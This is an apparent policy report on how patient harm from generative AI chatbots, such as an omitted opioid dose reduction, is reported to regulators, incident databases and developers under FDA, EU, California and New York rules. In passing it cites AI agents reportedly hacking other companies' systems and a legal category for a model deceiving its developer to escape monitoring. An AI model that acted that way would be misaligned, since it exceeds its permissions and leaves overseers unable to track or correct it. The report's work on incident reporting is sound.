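The FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* on 18 August 2026 and asked for comments by 19 October. The document contains 26 questions and does not change any rules. A health department spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the agency had not yet authorised a device that uses generative AI. That statement seems to conflict with UpDoc's clearance in December 2025, unless the department does not count UpDoc's language model as generative AI.

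The paper suggests judging risk by how far the software directs or takes action and how badly a wrong output could harm a patient. A chatbot that tells a doctor to give 4 mg of an opioid every four hours would score high on both. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the FDA also notes that adding "talk to your doctor" may not make an instruction less directive.

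The FDA discusses three main ways to monitor devices already in use. Makers could repeat their original tests at intervals, have independent clinicians review samples of the output, or watch for signs of worsening performance. Repeating the tests after each change to the model could catch a new tendency to omit dose reductions before anyone reported an injury.

The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale if its maker monitored it more closely afterwards. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, writes that the agency has suggested this before but has been reluctant to do it. She also thinks the FDA may need new legal powers for the monitoring, but she leaves that question open.

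Another proposal covers devices built on a different company's model. A hospital software firm might build a dosing tool on a model from OpenAI or Anthropic without knowing how that company trained it or when it will change. The model's developer could voluntarily give the FDA a confidential "master file" describing the model's training data, known failures, safety features and planned updates. With the developer's permission, the software firm could refer to the file in its own application without seeing the contents.

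A master file would not authorise the model for medical use, and the software firm would remain responsible for its own device. Hospitals could not read the file. FDA reviewers might learn from it that a model often omits warnings, but the FDA would not tell a doctor who asks the same model for a dose.

The paper's main limitation is that it covers only software that meets the definition of a device, so the proposals on monitoring and master files would not require OpenAI to monitor how clinicians use ordinary ChatGPT. *CDRH New* (2026), the FDA device centre's list of announcements, showed no new guidance on generative AI by 25 November.

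### Reporting a chatbot to a regulator today

A hospital can try to report a general chatbot voluntarily in the US, the UK or the EU, but the developer has duties under device law only if the chatbot is a medical device.

In the US, the hospital or doctor can report the harm through MedWatch. The report should name the chatbot and explain that its regulatory status is unclear. If the FDA accepts it as a device report, it is given a number beginning with "MW" and can appear in the public database. In the downloadable files, the sections for a manufacturer's findings are blank for voluntary reports. The FDA does not seem to have published a procedure for reports about products that aren't devices. FDA staff might file such a report, pass it to another office or set it aside, so the hospital should not assume that the developer will hear about it.

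A hospital can also send the FDA an allegation of regulatory misconduct, claiming that a company sells a device without authorisation. The FDA plans to handle these allegations in AEMS as well. Such an allegation would directly raise the question of whether the product is a device, and the claim would be stronger against a product marketed for health than against the general chatbot the morphine doctor used.

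In the UK, the hospital can report the harm through the Yellow Card scheme. If the MHRA decides that the chatbot is a medical device, it can pursue the developer under device law. If it decides otherwise, it could keep the report for information, but the developer would have no duty under that law to investigate.

In the EU, the hospital would report to its national authority, such as BfArM in Germany. For a suspected serious incident with a device, the authority must make sure the manufacturer learns of the clinician's report without delay. That duty applies only to devices, although the EU AI Act has separate reporting rules for some AI developers.

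Whichever regulator it chooses, the hospital should send the same account directly to the developer, with the conversation attached and the patient's details removed.

Regulators could make reports of chatbot harm more useful without first deciding whether each chatbot is a medical device. They could add a category for AI tools of unknown regulatory status, forward each report to the developer without naming the clinician, and publish the number of reports received for each product. A single misleading answer might not justify an investigation, but if ten hospitals reported that a chatbot had left out the same dose reduction, the regulator and the developer would have a specific fault to look for.

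## Public databases of AI incidents

Public databases of AI incidents cover all kinds of AI, from self-driving cars to fake videos, so they can include incidents involving a chatbot whether or not it is a medical device. However, most of their entries are based on news reports, so an injury that nobody has described in public is very unlikely to be recorded.

### From a news story to an entry

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, which encourages submissions even from people who doubt that the event qualifies. Editors accept or reject submissions under a growing set of rules. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviewed a collection of more than 750 incidents. Entry numbers had passed 1,800 by autumn 2026.

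The AI Incident Database's editorial guide defines an incident as an alleged event in which an AI system is implicated and people, property or the environment were harmed or nearly harmed. An "issue" is an alleged harm that has not happened yet or that nobody has detected. Editors record public allegations without ruling on every factual claim, which is why many titles include "allegedly" or "reportedly".

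Each entry has a description, a date, links to published reports, and lists of who allegedly developed the system, who deployed it and who suffered harm. Software may add a risk category, such as "false or misleading information". Entries have no separate fields for the user's question, the system's answer or the patient's medical outcome.

Medical entries in the AI Incident Database can lack basic details. In *Incident 1374* (2026), a nurse in Nevada told *Scientific American* about an AI sepsis alert that called for giving a dialysis patient intravenous fluids, which could have caused dangerous fluid overload. The nurse objected, and a physician ordered a different treatment. The entry lists the developer as unknown. The event happened "a few years" before the article, but the editor had no exact date and used the publication date, so a chart of incidents by year would put this near miss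 in 2026.

AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) is a similar collection. The public can suggest cases, and AIAAIC's own contributors decide which to add. They record details such as the system, its developer and deployer, the sector and the country. Because the collection includes controversies, an entry may not involve an injury. Its health cases include a World Health Organization chatbot that gave inaccurate information and an algorithm that delayed transplants for Black patients.

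The third database, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, belongs to the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. It is largely automatic. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes five steps:

1. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. The monitor takes the events tagged with AI concepts, about 1,000 a day.
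2. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, removes events that seem irrelevant. A larger one, GPT-4o, labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated. An incident is an event in which AI led to harm, and a hazard is one in which it plausibly could.
3. The models label each article about the event in the same way. If the articles' labels differ, the event takes the most common one.
4. Another model, o3-mini, writes a title and summary from three of the articles and adds details such as the severity and country.
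5. The same model compares the event with the most similar existing entries and merges any that match.

The OECD does not independently verify the news reports its monitor uses. It is still developing a way for people to submit incidents, and it plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions. Its methodology page gives the monitor's daily output as around ten incidents and hazards in one passage and 30 in another.

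The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, so later coverage will probably appear as a separate event. Hospital investigations usually take much longer. If a newspaper reported an overdose in March and then reported in June that a chatbot had contributed to it, the monitor could show two events, and only the second would mention the chatbot.

### The studies by Denecke and colleagues

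Denecke, Lopez-Campos and May (2025), in *The Unintended Harm of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, found 82 health-related incidents in AIAAIC, including 14 of high severity and one that was critical. They were particularly concerned about systems used for monitoring, prediction and diagnosis, including some not designed for those purposes, such as ChatGPT.

A larger study, *Uncovering AI's hidden risks* (Denecke, Rivera-Romero and colleagues, 2026), followed in February 2026. The researchers gathered 488 health-related records from 15 sources and removed duplicates, leaving 295 incidents from 2012 to 2025. About 40% of the records were repeats, so adding up the databases' totals would count many events more than once. The researchers used a language model to help sort the incidents by type and impact, then compared the types with five frameworks for classifying AI risks.

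A summary of the study by the company OwnYourAI gives the sizes of three groups:

| Type of incident | Number | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic and clinical errors | 120 | Misdiagnoses, other misleading outputs and malfunctions |
| Bias and health inequity | 92 | Discrimination that affects access to care or its quality |
| Privacy and surveillance | 77 | Improper use or sharing of health data |

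These categories describe what went wrong, not who relied on the system, so a doctor misled by ChatGPT and a patient misled by it would both fall into the first group. "Health-related" is also broad, since the incidents include one in which a chatbot encouraged an adolescent to kill his parents.

According to the same summary, 243 of the 295 incidents came from the United States and 57 from the UK. Adding the figures for China and for incidents with no specific location brings the total to 347, so some incidents are probably counted more than once. The American majority may reflect where journalists and lawyers publicise AI failures more than where patients are injured.

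The summary also contrasts the 295 incidents with about 4.4 million reports in the FDA's MAUDE database, roughly 15,000 times as many, and suggests that AI incidents are heavily underreported. They probably are, but this comparison is poor evidence of underreporting because most MAUDE reports concern devices without AI. Babic and colleagues' 943 reports about AI devices are a fairer comparison, at about three times the number of public incidents.

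### Looking for clinicians who used a chatbot

A search of the AI Incident Database in late 2026 found no entry in which a clinician acted on a general chatbot's answer about a patient. The search used three of the database's tags for people involved in incidents.

| Tag | Date of search | Entries | Clinician acted on a general chatbot's answer | Patient relied on a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
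| Doctors | 4 December | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Patients | 25 November | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| People seeking medical advice | 3 December | 25 | 0 | 3 |

Four entries appear under two tags, so the search covered 50 separate entries. Web searches with phrases such as "doctor used ChatGPT patient treatment" found no case in the databases either. The search did not include AIAAIC or the full text of every entry in the AI Incident Database.

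The five entries under the AI Incident Database's *Doctors* tag concern surgical robots, tools for predicting the course of COVID-19, the Nevada sepsis alert, a note-taking tool, and a Google search feature that wrongly attributed a criminal conviction to a German physician. The note-taking tool reportedly caused a false statement, in a urologist's letter to an Australian patient's GP, that the patient took small doses of psychedelic mushrooms. The urologist later corrected the letter.

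Two entries under the AI Incident Database's *Patients* tag come closer to unapproved chatbot use. In one, an employee at Johns Hopkins Bayview hospital in Baltimore reportedly uploaded patient data to an unapproved AI tool. In the other, radiology researchers at Weill Cornell Medicine in New York reportedly used patient data in AI tools without authorisation. Both entries concern the handling of patient data rather than bad advice from a chatbot.

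Patients who consulted chatbots themselves are easier to find. Of the 25 entries under the AI Incident Database's *People seeking medical advice* tag, 19 concern fake or AI-altered promotions for health products. Three describe patients who relied on a chatbot:

- A Florida pastor, Scott Winters, alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from going to hospital before doctors found blood clots in both lungs. His is the lawsuit mentioned earlier.
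- ChatGPT allegedly guided a woman in Seattle through reducing her seizure medication before her death.
- Perplexity, an AI search tool, reportedly misstated research on a type of leukaemia, which allegedly contributed to a patient's delayed treatment.

The tag leaves out two patient cases linked to the AI Incident Database's *Report 6695*. In one, a person went to hospital with bromide poisoning after ChatGPT reportedly suggested sodium bromide as a substitute for chloride. The other covers alleged harms in Hyderabad. According to the database's *General public of Hyderabad* page, a kidney transplant recipient there reportedly stopped taking prescribed medicines on a chatbot's suggestion. A search by tag therefore found only three of the five known patient cases, and it could miss a clinician's case just as easily.

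These databases include several cases of patients following a chatbot's bad advice but none of clinicians doing so, as one would expect from the way news reaches them. A patient usually has a record of the conversation, and the patient or a relative may want to publicise it. When a doctor follows bad advice, the doctor has the record and the patient may not know it exists. Court and professional records could still contain cases involving doctors.

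### Accuracy studies labelled as incidents

The OECD's monitor has counted tests of chatbots as incidents even though its entries describe no injured patient. One entry, *Microsoft Copilot AI Provides Dangerous Medical Advice* (2024), describes a study of Copilot's answers to 500 questions about medicines. The monitor treated the harm as real because Copilot gave "advice that could cause harm if relied upon". Under the OECD's definitions, an event that could cause harm is a hazard, not an incident.

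The OECD's summary in that entry also states that 42% of the incorrect advice "caused" mild to moderate harm. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 838*, about the same study, gives 42% as the share of responses that could cause moderate to severe harm. The two summaries differ on the severity of the harm, and the OECD's describes possible harm as if it had occurred.

The OECD's AI incident monitor labels similar studies differently. *AI Chatbots Frequently Misdiagnose Medical Cases, Study Finds* describes research at Mass General Brigham in which chatbots gave wrong diagnoses in over 80% of cases with incomplete information. The monitor called this an incident with "realized harm". *Study Finds ChatGPT Health AI Fails in Emergency Medical Triage* describes research in which the product failed to recommend emergency care in over half of serious cases, and the monitor called this an incident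 too. But it called a Penn State study, in which about one in four chatbot answers to health questions was wrong, only a hazard. *Study Finds AI Chatbots Frequently Give Inaccurate Medical Advice* (2026) justifies that label on the grounds that no actual harm had been reported, which seems just as true of the other two studies.

The OECD's monitor labels some beneficial events as incidents. The OECD's *FDA Approves AI System for Early Sepsis Detection, Reducing Mortality* (2026) describes a warning system credited with cutting sepsis deaths by nearly 20%. It was labelled an incident because AI had led to harm, "in this case, reduction of harm". The OECD's *ChatGPT Aids in Correct Diagnosis of Rare Disease* (2026), also labelled an incident, describes a woman in Cardiff whose doctors had misdiagnosed her for years. ChatGPT suggested an inherited nerve disorder, and a genetic test confirmed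 it.

Human editors are not always consistent either. The AI Incident Database does not count a study of altered street signs that fool image recognition as an incident, because nobody has yet exploited the weakness. For similar reasons, its editors downgraded *Incident 287*, in which the French company Nabla tested GPT-3 on medical tasks, to an issue. Yet the Copilot study was still listed as an incident in December 2026.

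These labels matter when researchers use the totals. *Portraying Ethical Risks of Medical AI* cites the OECD's monitor for 6,926 AI risk incidents that "occurred" in 2024, 360 of them related to healthcare. Readers could easily take that to mean 360 harmful events. The OECD also introduced its current labelling method only in November 2024 and is still applying it to older entries.

The OECD could prevent most of these mistakes by telling the model to name the injured person or group, and the injury, before labelling an event as an incident. Tests without an injured patient would then be labelled as hazards, and benefits would go in a separate category or be left out.

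### Why a quiet dosing error stays out

Winters went to hospital in July 2025. His lawyers filed the complaint a year later, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1609* (2026) followed nine days after the date on the complaint. Two of the three reports attached to the entry are news articles about the lawsuit, and the third is a press release from an organisation involved in bringing it. The entry has a named patient, a dramatic injury and a copy of the complaint because of the lawsuit.

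None of that would exist for the morphine overdose, since nobody had a reason to call a journalist. A journalist who heard of it might find a missed dose reduction less newsworthy than a pastor who nearly died. But if a chatbot often leaves out that reduction, the error could injure far more people.

Incidents can enter these databases without a lawsuit. The OECD's *ChatGPT's Misleading Medical Advice Delays Cancer Diagnosis* describes the case of Warren Tierney, an Irish father who put off seeing a doctor after ChatGPT told him that cancer was unlikely. He later learned that he had late-stage oesophageal cancer. But newspapers are more likely to print a story like his, about a young parent with a grave illness, than one about a near miss on a ward.

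Reiter (2026), in *AI in Healthcare*, writes that most people have never heard of these databases and so will not submit reports. He thinks case reports in medical journals are probably more accurate than reports on incident websites. Journals can also publish less newsworthy cases, if a clinician is willing to write them up.

Changes over time are hard to interpret for the same reason. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts coverage into 14 themes, including health, and finds that some receive a growing share of attention while others shrink or come and go. A rise in health entries could mean that more patients were injured or that more journalists were writing about chatbots.

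### What the counts can and cannot tell

Critics object that incident counts come without data on use, a gap that *From model failure to system harm* also notes in device reports. The AI Incident Database cites aviation as its model and notes that aviation deaths, adjusted for passenger miles, have fallen 81-fold since 1970. That adjustment requires data on use, which airlines have, but nobody publishes the number of clinical questions that doctors put to ChatGPT on their own accounts.

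Reporting habits also affect the totals. Research in other safety-critical fields has found that incentives and confidential reporting channels can strongly influence recorded incident rates, according to *The AI incident disclosure shadow*.

The number of entries depends on how often people use a product, how often that use injures someone, and how often the injury becomes public. In the earlier estimate for one hospital, chatbots injured four patients a year, and a report named a chatbot once every ten years. A thousand such hospitals would have 4,000 injured patients and 100 reports naming a chatbot each year. If one in 100 of those reports reached the news, the databases would gain one entry a year. A reader who finds no clinician cases in them can therefore conclude very little about how many patients chatbots have injured.

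Supporters can reply that the databases have uses besides counting incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists several uses of incident information, such as preventing repeats and revealing new risks. One well-documented case can be enough to reveal a new risk. A doctor who reads about the bromide poisoning learns to ask a confused patient about chatbots and unusual salt substitutes, however rare such cases are.

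Databases can also show who tends to be involved when AI fails, because they list developers and deployers. Someone could check whether the same company keeps appearing, or whether hospitals or their suppliers more often introduced the faulty tool. But these patterns partly reflect editors' choices. In the Johns Hopkins Bayview case, the AI Incident Database lists the hospital, healthcare workers and chatbot users as deployers, although the hospital had not approved the tool. It identifies the maker only by two general labels, "chatbot developers" and "large language model developers". It lists chatbot users among those harmed in the Winters case, but as a deployer in the Seattle case.

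Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, examined how well two incident trackers reveal risks to workers. A similar study of clinical cases would need a label for unapproved use, to distinguish a hospital that bought a faulty tool from one that didn't know the tool was being used.

The reply is convincing for new kinds of harm and partly convincing for responsibility. Neither use requires a complete count, but both require enough detail to distinguish kinds of failure, which the databases often lack in medical cases. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* notes that AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database were not designed specifically for healthcare.

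### A useful entry that protects the patient

*From model failure to system harm* proposes that reports of AI incidents in healthcare record the product and version, the clinical setting, the input and output, the user's response, what happened next and whether the problem recurred. A public entry can include much of this without identifying anyone if the hospital keeps the rest private. The table applies the idea to the morphine case, assuming the doctor had disclosed using the chatbot.

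| Item | Public entry | Kept by the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Name, version if known, personal account | The doctor's account details |
| Time | Quarter and year | Exact date and time |
| Place | Country and type of ward | Names of the hospital and ward |
| Patient | Adult taking regular oral morphine | Age, sex, diagnosis and record number |
| Conversation | Question and answer without identifying details | The original |
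| Clinician's decision | Prescribed 4 mg without a reduction | The doctor's name and interview |
| Outcome | Over-sedated, given naloxone, recovered | The chart |
| Evidence | Hospital compared the conversation with the prescription | The investigation file |
| Correction | Changes on the ward, and whether the hospital told the developer | Internal correspondence |
| Use | Number of similar questions, if known | Usage logs |

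The line on evidence would let readers tell a confirmed case from an allegation. A personal account will usually lack the information for the last line, and the entry should then say "unknown" so that nobody assumes the case was the only one.

Publishing only the quarter in which an incident happened protects the patient's privacy better than publishing the exact day. But it also makes the incident harder to trace to a version of the model, because the developer may have changed the model several times in those three months. The hospital could publish only the quarter and give the developer the exact time privately.

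A question about a rare disease could identify the patient to relatives or local staff, even if the entry omits names and gives only a country. In that case the hospital could describe the question in general terms, wait until it can combine several cases, or ask the patient for permission. The morphine question is easier to publish word for word, because many patients take 20 mg every four hours.

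The AI Incident Database normally requires a report published elsewhere, so to add the case, a hospital or patient safety organization could put a short anonymised account on its website and submit the link. Later cases might be easier to add because the database accepts "variants", cases with the same causes, harms and AI system as an existing incident, even if nobody has reported them elsewhere. Once one hospital had published an account of the missing dose reduction, a doctor who received the same answer from the same chatbot, with the same result, could submit that case directly.

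## What AI developers can see and must report

When a hospital reports harm to a developer, the developer learns the patient's outcome, which its own records rarely include. The developer may also be able to find the conversation and the model version, which the hospital usually can't see.

### What reaches the developer

Chatbots usually have buttons for rating an answer, which work best for mistakes the user spots at once. The doctor in the morphine case thought 4 mg looked right and would probably have rated the answer well, if at all. By morning the doctor had a sedated patient to look after and little reason to go back and change the rating. Ratings may therefore capture some near misses but few injuries.

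Developers can learn the outcome if a clinician describes it in a message to customer support. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim's 2025 study of nine safety-critical industries, found that some developers had no channel for reporting harm, and that existing forms did not always include a question about what harm had occurred. In a European Commission poll cited in the study, consumers who had reported problems with products went to the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% and a government agency 10%. A chatbot's developer is usually both service provider and manufacturer, so its own form might attract more reports than a regulator's.

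Developers also use software to classify conversations. Anthropic described one such system, Clio, in 2024. A model summarises conversations, leaving out identifying details, and groups similar ones so staff can see common topics without reading individual chats. OpenAI used automated classifiers for its 2025 study *How People Use ChatGPT*, which put about 6% of messages from personal accounts under health, fitness, beauty or self-care. That category includes messages about both opioid doses and skincare, and it doesn't separate clinicians' messages from patients'.

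A narrower search could be more useful. The developer could count questions about switching from morphine to hydromorphone and check how many answers left out the dose reduction, though it still couldn't tell a doctor from a student with an exam question. Occasionally a later message would reveal the outcome, for example if the doctor returned to the conversation to ask how much naloxone to give. Searching for such sequences may be the developer's best chance of finding, on its own, that a patient was injured, but it requires systematically analysing conversations about people's health.

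The developer can also report how many other users received the same faulty answer, a number that hospitals and incident databases lack. Suppose a hospital's report shows that the missing dose reduction can injure someone. The developer might then find 10,000 similar questions from the past month and see that 2,000 of the answers didn't mention a reduction.

### Terms on medical use

The main developers' general terms leave responsibility with the user. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies barred tailored medical advice without "appropriate involvement by a licensed professional", a condition the morphine doctor would have met. When businesses used Anthropic's models to give consumers health advice, its policy from the same year required a qualified professional to review that advice. Google, in its 2023 generative AI terms, told users not to rely on its services for medical advice. These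 clauses cover how people use an answer but not what they should do if it injures a patient.

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), now requires developers of the most powerful models to publish each new model's intended uses, any general restrictions on use, and a way for people to contact the company. But the law does not require developers to ask about injuries, investigate a clinician's message or reply to it.

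A form for clinicians could reuse the questions suggested earlier for hospital forms and add fields for the conversation, its exact time and what happened to the patient. It should also include a warning not to enter the patient's name.

### The European duty on model developers

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of four outcomes:

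- the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Injury to one patient can be enough to require a report. Without the word "indirectly", a developer could argue that the doctor's prescription caused the overdose. Slowed breathing that needed naloxone might well count as serious harm to health, although someone could dispute this because the patient recovered quickly.

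Article 55 of the Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to track, document and report serious incidents. EU law presumes systemic risk when training a model took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, so the duty covers the models behind the best-known chatbots. Reports go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The duty applies whether or not the developer intended the model for medicine, unlike duties under device law.

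The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out how developers can comply with the EU AI Act. It is voluntary, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. According to the law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, developers who follow the code have 10 days to report a death, 15 days to report serious harm to health, 5 days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 2 days to report disruption of critical infrastructure. They then update the report every four weeks, file a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident, and keep the documentation for at least five years.

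The code lists nine kinds of information for these reports. Two concern the developer's response and its recommendations to the authorities. The table shows who would have the other seven in the morphine case.

| Information | Developer | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Dates of the incident | Time of the conversation | Times of the doses and the recovery |
| Harm and victim | Nothing | The patient's chart |
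| Chain of events | Question and answer | The prescription, and the nurse's discovery |
| Model involved | The version | The product's name, if the doctor gives it |
| Evidence | The conversation, if kept | The chart, and perhaps a copy of the conversation |
| Root cause | Inputs, outputs and safeguards | Why the doctor accepted the dose |
| Patterns, including near misses | Similar conversations | Similar incidents on its wards |

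Without information from the hospital, the developer could not describe the harm and would probably not know there was anything to report. The deadlines run from when the developer becomes aware of the incident, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains for the two-day limit. A reasonable suspicion that the model was involved can be enough to start them. A European hospital could therefore start the 15-day period by sending the developer the conversation and a short account of the injury.

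Lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches, but their dispute concerns AI agents that hacked other companies' systems, not harm to patients. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the AI Office was looking into such incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that an incident involving OpenAI and the software platform Hugging Face was reportable but that future ones may not be. If a patient were injured, a developer could question, for example, whether an incomplete answer counts as an "incident or malfunctioning".

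The AI Office has been able to enforce the duties on model providers only since 2 August 2026, and it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

### The separate duty for high-risk systems

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. The European Commission's draft guidance, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), covers only this duty, not the one on model providers.

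artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives the article's start date as 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, kept that date but postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 73 will therefore probably have no practical effect before December 2027.

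Even then, it would do little for the morphine case. A general chatbot is high-risk only if its maker intends it for a listed use, such as triaging emergency patients. If the chatbot were a medical device, Article 73 would cover only infringements of fundamental rights, because device law already deals with injuries.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* will apply from 1 January 2027. Both laws require developers of "frontier models", meaning models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, to report "critical safety incidents", and both define these incidents in the same way.

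| Critical safety incident | Harm required | Does the morphine case qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) | Death or bodily injury | No, nobody interfered with the model |
| Harm from a "catastrophic risk" | Harm from a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | No, the risk was to one patient |
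| Loss of control of the model | Death or bodily injury | No, the model answered the question it received |
| The model deceives its developer to escape monitoring | None, but the deception must materially increase catastrophic risk | No |

The result would be the same if the same omission injured 60 people in different hospitals. Even if a court treated this as one incident, a catastrophic risk must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. Giving a doctor an incomplete answer about a dose involves none of these.

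Loss of control comes closest to covering patient harm, because neither law defines it or sets a minimum number of victims for it. An AI agent that changed a prescription against its instructions and injured the patient might qualify. A doctor who reads a chatbot's answer and decides to follow it is still in control.

The laws differ mainly in their reporting deadlines. California gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident, while New York gives them 72 hours from when they determine or reasonably believe that one has occurred. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states require the developer to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first failure to report and up to $3 million for each later one.

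Members of the public can also file reports, but the state offices may choose whether to review them. The form must include a question about why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, and the doctor in the morphine case would have no good answer.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), a state-commissioned study that SB 53 cites, called adverse event reporting a critical first step towards using data to judge the costs and benefits of regulation. SB 53's catastrophic threshold excludes most of the events that could provide such data on medical use.

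### Design choices from nine industries

Wei and Heim studied reporting in nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They found that few systems serve both learning and accountability. A company or clinician who expects a fine is less likely to volunteer information, so the two goals may need separate systems.

Governments mostly require companies to report severe harm, and unclear wording lets companies avoid reporting it. Some American states exempted encrypted data from their breach-reporting rules, and companies then did not report thefts where the thief also took the encryption key. States that closed this loophole had 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches.

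A duty to report injuries "caused by" a chatbot would leave a similar loophole, because the developer could always blame the clinician. A clearer rule would require a report whenever a care provider tells the developer about a death or serious injury and supplies the chatbot answer that the clinician followed. The developer could send a brief notice first and add its findings later.

The reporting threshold also determines the workload. Based on the earlier estimate for one hospital, a thousand similar hospitals would produce about 100 reports naming a chatbot each year. A duty to report every dangerous answer could produce 200,000 reports a year, most of them about answers that nobody followed.

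NASA's voluntary, confidential reporting system for aviation has received more than two million reports. Its railway version attracted only 23 of about 800 American railway companies. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would join such a scheme, because they compete with one another and guard technical details.

Clinicians may be easier to recruit as reporters than developers, because they can report without revealing how a model works. In one survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said protection from legal discovery would make them more likely to report. This supports giving clinicians a confidential channel even if developers have a separate legal duty to report.

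In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Another estimate is that near misses outnumber harmful events by up to 300 to one. The earlier estimate for one hospital is lower, at 40 to one, based on 160 dangerous chatbot answers that clinicians did not follow and four injuries.

A developer could collect some reports of possible patient harm by adding an option such as "this could have harmed a patient" to the feedback button in its product for clinicians. Complaints about style or slow replies could swamp the useful reports. Asking clinicians to name the drug or diagnosis and describe the error in one sentence would help staff sort the feedback.

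A report helps patients only if someone investigates it, changes something and checks that the change worked. These steps are immature for AI. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes incident analysis as at an early stage and lists the scope of mandatory reporting as an open question. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools an AI agent used, and make them available to investigators.

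A chatbot incident may require corrections by both the developer and the hospital. For example, the developer could make the model mention dose reductions, while the hospital adds a conversion table to its prescribing software. Each should tell the other what it has changed. Otherwise, the hospital might warn staff about a fault that no longer exists, or stop warning them before the fault is fixed.

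### Three ways to join the evidence

The hospital could report directly to the developer, the hospital and developer could work through a shared intake body, or a regulator could demand the chatbot conversation. The table compares these options.

| Question | Direct report | Shared intake body | Regulator with power over logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can start it? | Hospital or clinician | Hospital, clinician or patient | The regulator, perhaps after a complaint |
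| Can it obtain the conversation? | If the doctor shares it | If the doctor shares or flags it | Yes, if the developer still has it |
| Can it compare developers? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Must the developer respond? | Usually not | Only if it has agreed to | Yes |

**Direct reports** to the developer need no new institution, and the people who can change the model can receive them within a day. But the developer would be judging its own product and might keep the result to itself. Hospitals that reported the same fault would not know about each other's reports.

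Hospitals also have reasons to hesitate before writing to a developer. The letter could become evidence in a negligence case. American hospitals can't simply forward an analysis prepared in confidence for a patient safety organization, so they would have to write a separate factual account. The conversation is in the doctor's personal account, so the developer should not release it to an employer just because the employer asks.

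A shared intake body would let hospitals report patient harm involving any chatbot to one place. Wei and Heim point to the US Coast Guard's National Response Center, which takes reports of many kinds of incident and routes each to the right agency. ECRI's reporting network already does part of this for healthcare by investigating reports and alerting manufacturers. A shared body could also spot a fault that affects several chatbots, which no single developer would see.

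Removing names from a report protects the clinician but can make the conversation impossible to find. To solve this, the intake body would give the clinician a case number to enter in the chatbot's feedback box under the faulty answer. The developer could then match the report to the conversation without learning the name of the patient or hospital. This works only if the clinician cooperates and has not deleted the conversation.

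Another objection is that a new intake body could add to the paperwork. In American cybersecurity, for example, 22 federal agencies impose at least 45 reporting requirements. Hospitals are more likely to use the new body if it accepts copies of reports they have already written. Developers could also ignore what it sends them unless the law or a contract requires them to answer.

A regulator with power over logs can overcome a developer's refusal. The Digital Omnibus gives the AI Office such powers over AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, such as ChatGPT. The Office can demand information, order access to the system and require the company to retain data. It can also act on complaints, so a hospital that suspects a breach of the AI Act could ask it to investigate.

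These powers exist to enforce the AI Act, not to find out why a patient was injured. The AI Office can require a company to keep information only if the Office needs it to assess compliance, and it can use what it collects only for the purposes of the Act. A hospital should not expect to receive the conversation for its own investigation. The reporting provisions in California and New York give the state offices no comparable power to demand a conversation.

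Privacy is a stronger objection to this design than to the others. A request for every conversation about opioids would give a government agency information about thousands of patients and doctors, and clinicians who feared such requests might stop using accounts that keep a history. Wei and Heim also warn that firms may keep fewer records if they expect those records to be used in litigation.

Aviation offers a partial answer to the fear of blame. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes Chatzipanagiotis's proposal to improve the AI Act's incident reporting by separating reports from liability and creating independent investigation authorities. An investigator with no power to fine the developer or discipline the doctor could request a single chatbot conversation and publish only what went wrong.

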